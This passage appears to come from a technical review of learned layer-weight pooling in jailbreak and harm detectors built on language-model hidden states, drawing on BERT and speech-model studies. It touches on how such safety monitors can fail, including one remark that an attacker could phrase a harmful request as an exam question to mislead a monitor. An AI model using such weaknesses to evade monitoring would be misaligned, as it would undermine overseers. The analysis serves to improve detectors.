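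Growth can even increase the distance between classes without making them easier to tell apart. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to point the same way as the stream they are added to, and interpreted this as strengthening existing features. If a safe–unsafe difference is one of these features and the spread within each class grows in proportion, the raw distance rises but the overlap stays the same. They ran the test on maths problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

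A single coordinate can also dominate the distance. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found individual values more than 3,000 times the average. GRACE averages hidden states over tokens. If one token in each example held a value of 3,000 in the same coordinate, the average for that coordinate would be about 60 in a 50-token example and 30 in a 100-token one. The difference in length alone would put the two examples 30 apart, compared with GRACE's margin of 2.0.

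A layer's scale can push its weight in the opposite direction when a classifier is trained along with the weights. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, learned layer weights on frozen speech models. In several large models, the last layer had very small values and got an extremely large weight. In one of these models, wav2vec 2.0, that layer held no useful information for the tasks they examined layer by layer. They inferred that the weights were both evening out the layers' scales and picking out the informative layers.

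One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vectors it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2020 for attention weights between tokens. If two layers have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and states of length 10 and 100, the products are 7 and 30, so the layer with the smaller weight supplies most of the pooled vector. This helps interpret a finished profile, but it can't undo the effect of scale on the training that produced it.

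Yang and colleagues instead normalised every layer's features before pooling, which left task performance unchanged. A distance loss would need a new margin after this step. If every state has length 1, two pooled vectors can be at most 2 apart, and almost no pair would reach GRACE's margin. But standard layer normalisation gives a state of 4,096 numbers a length of about 64. Two such states are 2.0 apart when their cosine similarity is 0.9995, so nearly every pair would reach the margin before training began.

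### Many profiles with the same loss

Meeting the margin too easily causes a different problem. Suppose the safe and unsafe vectors are identical after layer 1 and 6 apart after layer 2, and the margin is 2. The pooled vectors are then 6α_2 apart, so the loss is zero whenever layer 2 has at least a third of the weight. Equal weights already meet this condition, so training that starts from them leaves half the weight on layer 1, even though the two vectors are identical there.

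The same thing can happen with any number of layers. Pooled distances change smoothly with the weights, so if every pair satisfies the margin with slack, small changes to the weights leave the loss at zero. A region of profiles therefore has zero loss. The gradient is also zero throughout that region, and the weights stop changing soon after entering it. Where they enter depends on the starting weights and the optimizer.

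Most of Khanna and colleagues' safe–jailbreak pairs were probably separated by well over the margin, since the average distance after training was 5.31, more than two and a half times the margin. A few pairs that remained too close could still have kept the loss above zero, and they would then have had an outsized influence on the profile.

Two other parts of GRACE's training could in principle determine which of the profiles that satisfy both margins it reaches. The preference loss never reaches zero, so it keeps changing the weights, in a direction that depends on the trained alignment head. Weight decay pulls all the scores towards zero, which favours equal weights, but at GRACE's listed settings it would shrink a score by only about 0.025% over the roughly 844 steps estimated earlier, which is far too little to determine the profile.

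Similar neighbouring layers make the profile even less certain. Moving a small amount of weight, ε, from layer 20 to layer 21 changes the pooled vector by ε u_21, so the loss barely changes if layer 21's update, u_21, is small. Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B have very high cosine similarity, often close to 1, and that updates are much smaller relative to the residual stream from around the middle of the network onward, except in the last few layers. The total weight on a band of similar layers is therefore better determined than the weight on any one of them.

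The similarity between neighbouring layers' states also smooths the weight profile. Raising layer l's softmax score by a small ε moves the pooled vector p by about ε α_l (h_l − p). Two neighbours with similar states and weights therefore get almost the same gradient, so their scores rise and fall together. A broad peak over layers 12–20 could appear even if only one of those layers did something important.

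*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) gives some evidence of the effect from models that use softmax weights over depth in their own computation. In a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers when the weights applied to hidden states, but stayed at about 0.6 when they applied to the changes between successive states. Luo and colleagues attribute the flatter weights to the redundancy of running sums and call them near-uniform, although 0.2 is well above the 0.04 that an even split over 28 states would give.

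The comparison is confounded because one version replaced the stream with the weighted blend and the other added the blend to it. Luo and colleagues also used their own reimplementation of Attention Residuals. It blends cumulative states, whereas *Depth Memory* describes the original as blending layer outputs. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about the Kimi design. It is more relevant to layer pooling, which also blends cumulative states.

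### A three-layer example

GRACE's merging penalty works against layers with large vectors. An invented three-layer model shows the effect, using GRACE's margins of 2.0 for separation and 1.0 for merging. At each layer, the safe vector is equally far from the unsafe vector and the jailbreak vector, so the separation penalty counts any shortfall twice.

| Layer | Safe to each harmful vector | Unsafe to jailbreak | Ratio | Separation penalty | Merging penalty | Loss |
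|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Layer 3 has the best ratio because its harmful vectors are close together compared with their distance from the safe one. But it has the highest loss, and layer 2 has the lowest. Multiplying every vector at layer 3 by 0.15 would reduce its distances to 3 and 0.75 and its loss to zero, without changing the information at that layer.

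That compares the layers one at a time, but training produces a blend, which can give stranger results. Suppose the three triangles point the same way, so distances in a blend are close to weighted averages of the layers' distances. With equal weights, the unsafe and jailbreak vectors are 2.13 apart and the loss is 1.13, all of it from merging. Training reduces layer 3's weight. It also favours layer 1 over layer 2, because layer 1 has the smallest unsafe–jailbreak distance.

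Plain gradient descent in small steps reaches zero loss with weights of about 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. Layer 1 gets the most weight, although it is the worst layer at separating safe from harmful by either measure. Adam moves all three scores at nearly the same speed, so it would give layers 1 and 2 about 0.465 each. A run that started with weights of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 would already have zero loss, so its weights would never change. The model and the data are the same in every case, but different layers appear to matter depending on the optimizer and the starting weights.

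The two margins together can also produce a peak in the middle layers when no layer is more informative than any other. Suppose the safe vector and two harmful vectors form a triangle that has the same shape at every layer but a different size, with the safe vector four times as far from the harmful vectors as they are from each other. The loss is zero at layers where the safe distance is between 2 and 4. Smaller triangles fail the separation margin and larger ones fail the merging margin. If the safe distance grows by a constant factor per layer, from 1 at the first of 30 layers to 8 at the last, the zero-loss layers are 11 to 20.

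Those sizes are made up, and other growth rates would move the window. Still, the two published profiles are consistent with this explanation. GRACE's weights peak in the middle, while AQI's, trained without a merging term to penalise large vectors, rise and then level off. The studies also differed in their data and in how they turned scores into weights, so scale is only one possible explanation. Khanna and colleagues could test it by normalising the layers, resetting the margins and checking whether the peak stays at layers 12–20.

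### Information that is present but hard to extract

Even if the problems of scale and uniqueness were solved, a layer's weight would not measure how much information about harm the layer contains. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, rules that out. If B is calculated from A, and C is calculated from B alone, then C can hold no more information about A than B does. Layer 12's output is calculated only from the hidden states after layer 11 and the model's fixed parameters. The full set of hidden states after layer 12, one for every token, therefore holds no more information about the prompt, including whether it is harmful, than the full set after layer 11.

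The vectors that the model looks up before layer 1 runs, taken in order, identify the text exactly, so no later layer's vectors can contain more information about it. If layer weights measured the information in each layer's full set of vectors, no layer could have a higher weight than the input.

The theorem covers the full set of states, but a single token's state can gain information from layer to layer. The last token of a chat prompt is usually part of the template, so its starting vector is the same for a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a poem. Only attention can add information about the request to it. Csordás and colleagues infer from the direction of the earliest updates that the first layers mainly gather context from nearby tokens. In a study that pools the final token's state, a low weight on the first layers may therefore mean that the state doesn't yet contain information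 about the request.

An average over tokens can also gain information from one layer to the next. "Help my sister escape, not her attacker" and "Help her attacker escape, not my sister" contain the same words. If a model handles word order only inside its attention steps, the two sentences have practically identical averages before layer 1. After a few layers, each token's state can reflect the words around it, so the averages can differ.

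Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure that fits what probes detect. Their motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In the ordinary sense the message contains a lot of information about the plans, but someone who can't break the code can't use it. Usable information depends on who, or what, is trying to make the prediction. For a hidden state H, a label Y and a set V of allowed predictors, it is

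I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H).

The last term is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves with access to the hidden state. The term before it is the lowest error without that access. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing inequality applies. The inequality may not hold when V is restricted. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same example to show this, since decrypting a text increases its usable information even though it adds no new information.

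A layer can do the same for a linear probe. Suppose a model receives four equally common requests: "help me hurt her", "help me not hurt her", "help me protect her" and "help me not protect her". The state after layer 8 has one entry for "hurt" and another for "not", and we label a request harmful when exactly one of the two words is present. The two entries determine the label, so the state holds one bit of information about it. But a linear probe trained to give probabilities can do no better than assign every request a 50% chance of being harmful, so its usable information is zero. If layer 9 computes whether exactly one of the words is present and writes the result as a new entry, the usable information rises to one bit while the total remains one bit.

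*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property, yet little of it may be usable if the property is encoded in a highly nonlinear form. Layer weights track usable information, or what Yang and colleagues call accessibility, which is how easily a shallow classifier can extract the information.

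The losses in GRACE and AQI are narrower still, because they depend only on the distance between examples. Suppose the safe and unsafe class averages are 0.5 apart at some layer, and every example lies within 0.01 of its class average. A linear probe would separate the classes perfectly, but with a margin of 2.0, AQI's loss would still penalise every safe–unsafe pair at that layer by about 1.5. An early layer can therefore get a low weight even when every harmful request can already be distinguished from every harmless one using its hidden states.

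## Do learned weights find the best layers?

Researchers can test how often learned weights miss a good layer by training a separate classifier on each layer of a frozen model, measuring how well each one does on new examples, and checking whether the best layers also have the largest weights. The most direct tests use speech models, but the argument over how to interpret the weights began with BERT.

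### BERT and the language pipeline

BERT is a transformer that processes text in both directions, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Tenney and colleagues studied a version with 24 layers. They wanted to know whether it handles language in the order that older software did, starting with parts of speech and ending with coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For each of eight labelling tasks they trained a classifier on softmax-pooled hidden states and summarised the weights by their centre of gravity:

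centre of gravity = 1 × α_1 + 2 × α_2 + … + L × α_L.

The input vectors also get a weight, α_0, which counts for zero in this sum.

Their second measure comes from test scores. They trained a series of classifiers, the first with access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. If S_l is the score with access up to layer l, the gain from that layer is Δ_l = S_l − S_(l−1), and

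expected layer = (1 × Δ_1 + 2 × Δ_2 + … + L × Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L).

An invented four-layer model shows how the two can differ:

| Layer | Weight | Score with access up to this layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 60 | |
| 1 | 0.10 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 88 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 90 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is 2.75, but the expected layer is 1.4, because most examples need only layer 1.

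In BERT, both measures gave the same order of tasks: parts of speech, the structure of phrases and sentences, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference. But they gave different depths. The weights were concentrated in layers 9–20, while for many tasks the largest gains in score came in layers 1–7. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow statistics. They also noticed that the highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score. A running sum of layer outputs would produce this pattern, since the state after the last useful layer also contains what the earlier layers added.

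A centre of gravity can also be misleading when the weights are nearly even. A uniform profile over layers 0–24 and a sharp peak at layer 12 both have their centre at 12. The weights were close to uniform for two of the semantic tasks, so Tenney and colleagues had good reason to also report how far each profile was from uniform.

The agreement on order only modestly supports the weights, because the cumulative classifiers also use learned layer weights and the gain measures only what a layer adds to the layers before it.

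In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this study and a related one and concluded that the evidence for a separation by layer was inconclusive. Using GridLoc, their own probe that also takes account of token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those based on depth. This led them to doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

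*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) objected to using learned weights to judge which layers matter. An earlier study had found a large weight on the input vectors of XLNet, a relative of BERT, and concluded that the model relies heavily on them for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues found that these vectors are far shorter than XLNet's other hidden states, so the large weight may only have compensated for their shortness.

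They measured each layer separately instead, by how much its hidden states help to compress the labels. Suppose someone has the hidden states of N examples and needs their labels, each of which is one of K possibilities. Sending the labels without a probe takes N × log2(K) bits. With a probe, the sender needs bits only for what the probe fails to predict, counted as it learns from larger and larger portions of the data. The compression is the first number of bits divided by the second, and a value of 1 means that the hidden states didn't help.

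On labelling grammatical dependencies, XLNet's input vectors scored lowest of its 13 sets of vectors, at 5.0, and layer 6 scored highest, at 14.1. Across all five tasks, which included coreference, compression scores started relatively low and rose towards the middle layers. Compared with BERT, the same method placed linguistic information earlier in XLNet and later in ELECTRA, although all three models have 12 layers.

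### Direct tests on speech models

Speech models turn a recording into hidden states much as language models do with text. Researchers often compare speech models by using layer pooling and training a small task model on the pooled states. This produces layer weights for many tasks, which researchers can compare with how well each layer performs on its own.

In *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) made this comparison for two families of models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. For each task, from recognising speech sounds to classifying what a speaker wants, they trained the task model on one layer at a time (every other layer in the large models) and then on a learned blend of all the layers.

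They compared weights with performance using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.66 over ten combinations of task and model, so the weights did contain information about which layers worked well. Pasad and colleagues also used a simpler measure, scoring how closely each layer's states matched the identity of the spoken word. The scores came from canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate as strongly as possible. Their average correlation with task performance was higher, at 0.90, even though they were the same for every task and the weights had been trained for each one.

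A correlation like 0.66 says little about whether the top layer is right. Suppose six layers rank A, B, C, D, E, F by performance, and B, C, A, D, F, E by weight. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the correlation is

1 − 6 × 8 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77.

The rankings agree quite well overall, but the best layer has only the third-highest weight.

Pasad and colleagues describe no step that puts the layers on a common scale, so differences in scale may have lowered the 0.66. Single-layer performance is also an imperfect standard, because training can fail by chance and make a layer look worse than it is. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model never trained successfully on speech recognition, although their states matched the identity of speech sounds fairly well.

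Not every simple measure picks layers better than the learned weights do. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) tested the effective rank of a layer's states, roughly the number of independent directions they use. Layers 6 and 9 had higher ranks than layer 3, but speaker identification was less accurate from their states. The successful measure in Pasad and colleagues' study used word labels, and most of their tasks depend on words.

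Yang and colleagues avoided the scale problem by using the weights they had learned from normalised features, which they compared with the performance of individual layers. Because of the computing cost, they measured only odd-numbered layers. The correlations were mostly lower than Pasad and colleagues' average:

| Task | Rank correlation between weight and performance |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 |
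| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition (speech sounds) | 0.39 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

Even when weights and layer performance are moderately correlated, the largest weight can miss the best layer. This happened on speaker identification in both models that Yang and colleagues plotted, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. Performance changed smoothly from layer to layer but the weights did not, perhaps because many ways of dividing weight among similar layers give nearly the same loss. Yang and colleagues concluded that the weights are unreliable for interpreting a model and recommended testing each layer alone.

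It is fair to call the weights "unreliable", but they weren't useless, since the three middling correlations in the table are positive and statistically significant. These correlations may also be too low, because each probably combines several models. Their p-values fit about 30 measurements per task, and a 24-layer model has only 12 odd-numbered layers. Weights sum to one within each model, so they don't show which model is better, and mixing good and bad models would weaken the correlation.

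In voice conversion, where the task is to make one person's speech sound like another's, the best single layer beat the blend in every model Yang and colleagues tested. For HuBERT Large, the best layer had a distortion of 7.06, compared with 7.22 for the blend. Yang and colleagues attribute this to layers rich in speaker information, which mislead the training. The task model learns from recordings of the target speaker, so the input and output voices are the same during training, and information about that voice does no harm. At test time the input comes from someone else, and information about that person's voice leaks into the output.

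Weights trained on safety data could fail in the same way. In GRACE, layers that detect the style of an exam question would help separate safe examples from harmful ones, but they could mislead a monitor when an attacker writes a harmful request in that style.

### Where weights and other measures agree

Speech enhancement had the highest correlation in Yang and colleagues' table, and a different measure gives a similar result. Hung, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement*, passed clean and noisy versions of the same recordings through three speech models. At each layer, they normalised the hidden states and measured the average squared distance between the two versions. Layers with larger distances got more weight, with a correlation of at least 0.85 in all three models. When they trained one model further on speech enhancement, both the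 distances and the weights rose in the first and last few layers.

This is good evidence that weights can follow a real property of the layers. But the distance between clean and noisy states doesn't measure how well a layer removes noise. Hung and colleagues also left out the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 because earlier work had found them peculiar, and the weights are most likely to mislead when a layer is unusual.

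Learned weights and single-layer accuracy also agree in BERT, though less closely. In *What Does BERT Learn About Prosody?*, Kakouros and O'Mahony (2023) trained layer weights for two tasks on three collections of speech transcripts, and also tested layers one at a time. For parts of speech, the weights concentrated in layers 0–4, and the most accurate single layer was 1 or 2 in every collection. For prominence (which words a speaker stresses), the weights were spread over layers 2–8 with a peak at layer 3. Kakouros and O'Mahony didn't calculate a correlation, but in all three collections the layer at the peak was less than one percentage point below the best layer in accuracy.

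The weights had a better chance of changing here than in GRACE. Kakouros and O'Mahony used a learning rate of 0.01 for them, more than 300 times the rate Khanna and colleagues list, so that the weights could adjust quickly. They also averaged the weights over five runs.

On their largest collection, the best single layer labelled 90.1% of parts of speech correctly, and the blend 98.5%. Some of the difference may come from the classifiers, but a gap this large suggests that layers can complement each other. A layer that does poorly alone might then need a large weight because it adds information the others lack. In that case, the weights could be right for the blend even if they don't match single-layer performance, but it would be a mistake to use them to choose one layer.

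### Newer work, including chat-model families

Researchers still interpret layer weights despite the speech results. *TS-SUPERB* (2025), a benchmark for picking out one speaker from a mixture, takes a peak in the weights at layer 10 as a sign that the top layers encode meaning. *VARAN* (2025) repeated the finding that weights don't correlate with layer performance, but noted that the advantage of a single layer varies between models.

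*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) tests a different shortcut in language models, scoring a layer's importance by the cosine similarity of hidden states. It compares these scores with the performance lost when the layer is removed. The two correlate somewhat, but the scores are too noisy to rank layers reliably. In OLMo, layer 16 scores very low, yet removing it does substantial damage because a small change grows through the later layers. The result doesn't concern learned weights, but it is a reason to test any shortcut for measuring a layer's importance in language models too.

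Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, applied layer pooling to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes predict whether a model took an answer from its prompt or from memory. To make training examples, they tested whether the model could name a person, place or thing mentioned in a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so the model had to find it in the text.

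Brink and colleagues' probe scales the states at every layer to the same length, which removes the main effect of vector size, then blends the layers with softmax weights and applies a linear classifier. At the first token the model generates, this probe raised macro-F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both classes equally) from about 0.84 with the final layer alone to about 0.92. The weights were negligible outside layers 10–24, and training could change them more than enough to produce such a peak. The training set for Llama takes about 272 steps per pass at a learning rate of 0.002, so in ten passes a layer's score before the softmax could move by up to about 5. The corresponding estimate for GRACE was 0.025.

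The position of the peak depended on which token they used:

| Model | Peak at the first generated token | Peak at the last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 18 |

Both columns show the same property for the same models, but Mistral's peak differs by five layers between them. This difference matters when comparing GRACE, which averages over tokens, with AQI, which uses the final token according to one description.

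Brink and colleagues' second probe replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network and softmax with sparsemax. They chose sparsemax because softmax weights tend to spread across many layers when the classifier is a small neural network. A more flexible classifier may be able to extract the same information from many different blends of layers, so favouring a few layers would help little. If so, whether the weights are flat or peaked depends partly on the choice of classifier.

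The sparsemax probe scored slightly higher on the main test but was less robust. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, its accuracy fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the linear probe's was 0.72. They attribute the drop to the more complex classifier learning shortcuts. Because the two probes differed in both classifier and weighting, we can't tell from this result whether sparsemax helped or hurt.

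Brink and colleagues didn't compare their learned weights with a test of each layer on the same data. The nearest comparison is with an earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, which uses the best single layer for a similar task. That layer was 11 in Llama, 10 in Mistral and 22 in Qwen. Brink and colleagues' weights at the first generated token peak at layer 16 in Llama, 19 in Mistral and 21 in Qwen, so the two agree closely only for Qwen. However, the earlier probe had different training data and used the last token of the input, so the differences in layer may have nothing to do with the weights.

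### From speech and BERT to safety

Hidden states are running sums in chat models, as they are in BERT and the speech models, so pooling can give a layer a misleading weight in any of them for the same reasons. Given the speech results, it is unsafe to assume that the layer with the largest weight is the best one, even after normalisation.

The particular layers and correlations don't carry over to chat models. BERT and the speech models process a whole input at once, while each token in a chat model can draw only on earlier ones. The training goals also differ. Pasad and colleagues found that models trained to reconstruct features close to their input, such as wav2vec 2.0, lose information about words in their highest layers, because those layers become more like the input again. A chat model's last layers are instead trained to predict the next token.

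GRACE and AQI also train the weights differently from the speech and BERT studies, which trained them together with a classifier for the task. GRACE and AQI mainly reward distance between examples, a less direct guide to how well a layer separates the classes. The correlation of 0.66 is therefore not a fair estimate for GRACE or AQI, and the true figure could well be lower.

Both safety studies omitted the single-layer test, but telling exam questions from jailbreaks may be too easy a task for it. If 20 layers all exceed 99% accuracy, their ranking is mostly noise, and a low correlation between weight and accuracy would not be evidence against the weights. Testing on kinds of attack absent from training, and on harmless requests that resemble them, would separate the layers better. It would also help to report, alongside the correlation, how much accuracy is lost by using the layer with the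 largest weight.

Brink and colleagues' linear probe trains in under a minute on stored hidden states, so testing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B one by one should take about half an hour. Repeating the test with five random seeds should take an afternoon.

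## One profile for all prompts, or one for each

GRACE and AQI, like most of the speech and BERT studies, learn one layer-weight profile and apply it to every input. But harm may become detectable at different layers in different prompts, because a blunt request for a bomb recipe contains obvious words, while a jailbreak may hide the same request in a story. Varying the weights by prompt could help a detector catch both, although each weight would then show how much the detector relies on a layer for one prompt rather than for all of them.

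### From 32 numbers to half a million

Static pooling trains one score per layer for all prompts. Per-category pooling trains a separate profile of scores for each kind of prompt, such as jailbreaks and toxic prompts, so each new prompt must be assigned to a category before pooling. If the categories were "safe" and "harmful", assigning the category would already be the detector's task.

Prompt-dependent pooling avoids categories by computing the weights from the hidden states. The part that does this is often called a gate. In a simple version, training learns a query q, which is a vector as wide as a hidden state, and an offset b_l for each layer. If h_l(x) is the hidden state for prompt x after layer l, the layer's score is

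s_l(x) = q · h_l(x) + b_l,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights blend the states as before:

α_l(x) = e^(s_l(x)) / (e^(s_1(x)) + … + e^(s_L(x)))

p(x) = α_1(x) h_1(x) + … + α_L(x) h_L(x).

If every entry of q is zero, the scores are the same for every prompt and the result is static pooling. The gate can therefore do everything a static profile can, but it needs many more trained numbers. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the counts are these:

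| Version | Trained numbers |
|---|---|
| Static profile | 32 |
| One profile for each of three categories | 96 |
| One query and 32 offsets | 4,128 |
| A separate query for each layer and 32 offsets | 131,104 |
| States first reduced to 128 numbers, then one query and 32 offsets | 524,448 |

With 9,000 training examples, a static profile has about 281 examples per trained parameter, and a single query has about two. Two can be enough, since an ordinary linear probe on one layer has as many parameters as the query. But the query's extra parameters leave more room for shortcuts, such as choosing layers by a prompt's topic or style.

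The gate also changes much faster than a static profile during training. At GRACE's listed settings, as estimated earlier, a static score could move by only about 0.025. Each of the query's 4,096 entries could also move by 0.025. If the entries of a hidden state have an average size of 0.1, a layer's score could then move by up to 4,096 × 0.025 × 0.1, or about 10, which is enough to put nearly all the weight on one layer. An experiment that trains both versions at the same learning rate may therefore compare a sharply peaked gate with a static profile that has barely changed.

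Khanna and colleagues describe GRACE's profile both as fixed across prompts and as varying with them. In their limitations section, they call it "static and prompt-invariant" and propose prompt-dependent pooling as future work. In their FAQ, however, they write that jailbreak prompts activate deeper layers more strongly than toxicity prompts, and conclude that the profile "is not a static prior". Their method trains one vector of scores for all prompts, so a jailbreak and a toxic prompt get identical weights unless the profile is retrained for each category.

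The observation about deeper layers could still be true of what those layers contribute to the pooled vector, rather than of their weights. Layer l contributes α_l h_l, and h_l depends on the prompt. If a deep layer has a weight of 0.05 and its hidden state has norm 60 for a jailbreak and 40 for a toxic prompt, its contribution has norm 3 for the jailbreak and 2 for the toxic prompt. That difference would come from the hidden states, and its cause might be as simple as the length of the prompts.

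### What a single profile can cost

Suppose a probe can detect harm in toxic prompts only at layer 10 and in jailbreaks only at layer 20. At the right layer, its reading is on average S higher for a harmful prompt than for a harmless one. Readings also vary for reasons unrelated to harm, and this noise has standard deviation σ at both layers. A detector that reads only the right layer has a signal-to-noise ratio of S/σ.

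A static profile that gives each layer a weight of one half also halves the signal for both kinds of prompt. A classifier could make up for that by doubling its coefficients (GRACE's fixed margin could not). The lasting damage comes from the other layer, which adds noise and no signal. If the noise in the two layers is independent, the blend has noise of

√(σ²/4 + σ²/4) ≈ 0.71σ,

and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5/0.71, or 71% of the ideal. If both layers share the same noise, blending doesn't reduce it at all and the ratio falls to 50%. For a correlation ρ between the two, the fraction is 1/√(2(1 + ρ)), which gives 58% when ρ is 0.5. The hidden state after layer 20 is the one after layer 10 plus ten updates, so some of the noise is probably shared and the loss probably lies between the two extremes.

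The effect on a detector can be large. If S is three times σ, the noise follows a normal distribution and the alarm threshold is halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, the results are:

| What the detector reads | Signal-to-noise ratio | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| The right layer | 3.0 | 7% |
| Equal blend, independent noise | 2.1 | 14% |
| Equal blend, shared noise | 1.5 | 23% |

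A gate achieves the 7% miss rate only if it always picks the right layer. When it puts all the weight on the wrong layer, the detector misses 93% of harmful prompts. If the noise is independent, a gated detector misses more harmful prompts overall than the equal blend once the gate picks the wrong layer for about 9% of them. If the noise is shared, this threshold is about 18%.

This case also depends on the toxic prompt's signal disappearing between layers 10 and 20. If the signal survives intact and the noise doesn't grow, a static profile with all its weight on layer 20 detects both kinds of prompt. Flexible weights help when later layers erase an early signal or add enough noise to hide it.

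### When the choice of layer gives away the answer

A gate can also make a profile misleading while the detector works perfectly. Suppose harm is visible at layer 5 but has left no trace in the state after layer 20. A gate that chooses between these two layers could give the following scores and weights:

| Prompt | Layer 5 score | Layer 20 score | Layer 5 weight | Layer 20 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
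| Harmless | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Harmful | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Layer 20 has the same score for every prompt. Harmful prompts lower the score of layer 5, and because the weights must sum to one, layer 20 gains the weight that layer 5 loses. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is always 0 at layer 5 and always 10 at layer 20. In the pooled vector, that entry is 8.8 for harmful prompts and 1.2 for harmless ones, so a classifier can separate them by that entry alone. The profile for harmful prompts peaks at layer 20 because the gate gives that layer the most weight, but the information about harm comes from layer 5, and layer 20 holds none.

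Real models have many such differences between layers, since hidden states tend to grow with depth. A static profile can't pass on a label in this way, because its weights are the same for every prompt and so carry no information about any particular one.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with images. The paper examined L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector picks the parts of an input that are supposed to matter, and a predictor receives only those parts and predicts the class. When the selector was limited to one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, the pair still reached 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

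Jethani and colleagues also proved that, for methods that penalise selecting many features, the best solution selects at most one feature per example if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. Harm detection has two classes, so a 32-layer model has more than enough layers for a code. The proof covers methods that hide features outright, whereas softmax pooling blends all the layers and usually has no penalty for using many. Softmax pooling could still develop a code, but it doesn't have to.

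Their other result concerns information used to choose where to look. Suppose a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. The selector can use the blood test to choose the right kind of image, then leave the test out of its explanation. The predictor doesn't need the test, because the choice of image already shows which case applies. A gate that identifies the prompt type from layer 5 and then reads harm from layer 10 or 20 would do the same. Its profile would correctly show where harm can be read but omit layer 5, which determined the choice.

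One could check whether the 32 weights alone predict the label, but a positive result would be ambiguous. If the query points along the direction of harm, the gate gives most weight to whichever layer shows harm most strongly. Harmful prompts then tend to get more peaked profiles than harmless ones, even if the peaks are in the right places.

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, is better. It trains a new predictor on random selections of features, keeping each feature with probability one half, so the predictor never learns the selector's code. It then measures how well this predictor does on the features the selector chose. For layers, this would mean training a classifier on randomly drawn layer weights and then giving it the gate's weights. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the original classifier had relied on the weights as a code. Retraining on the gate's weights would not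 reveal this, because the classifier could learn the code again.

### The dispute over attention

Weights that a softmax computes from the input are a form of attention. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied networks that classify text by weighting its words. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

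Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, so they hadn't shown that a trained model could have arrived at those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed further tests, including comparing the model with one that uses uniform weights and repeating the training from different random seeds.

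Jain and Wallace's objection applies especially to layers, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and moving weight from one to the next often changes very little. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are just as relevant, but the accounts of pooling in GRACE and AQI don't include two of them, the comparisons with uniform weights and across repeated seeds.

### Why an average of profiles is not the static profile

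A researcher who wants one map of the layers might average a gate's weights over many prompts. In the leaking example, an equal mix of harmless and harmful prompts gives each layer an average weight of 0.5. With those weights, the revealing entry equals 5 for every prompt, so the classifier learns nothing from it. A static profile trained with a classifier on the same prompts would favour layer 5, the only layer with information about harm. The average therefore doesn't reproduce the gate's behaviour or match the profile that static training would find.

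The reason is that a prompt's weights and its hidden states vary together. For each layer,

average of α_l h_l = (average of α_l) × (average of h_l) + covariance of α_l and h_l.

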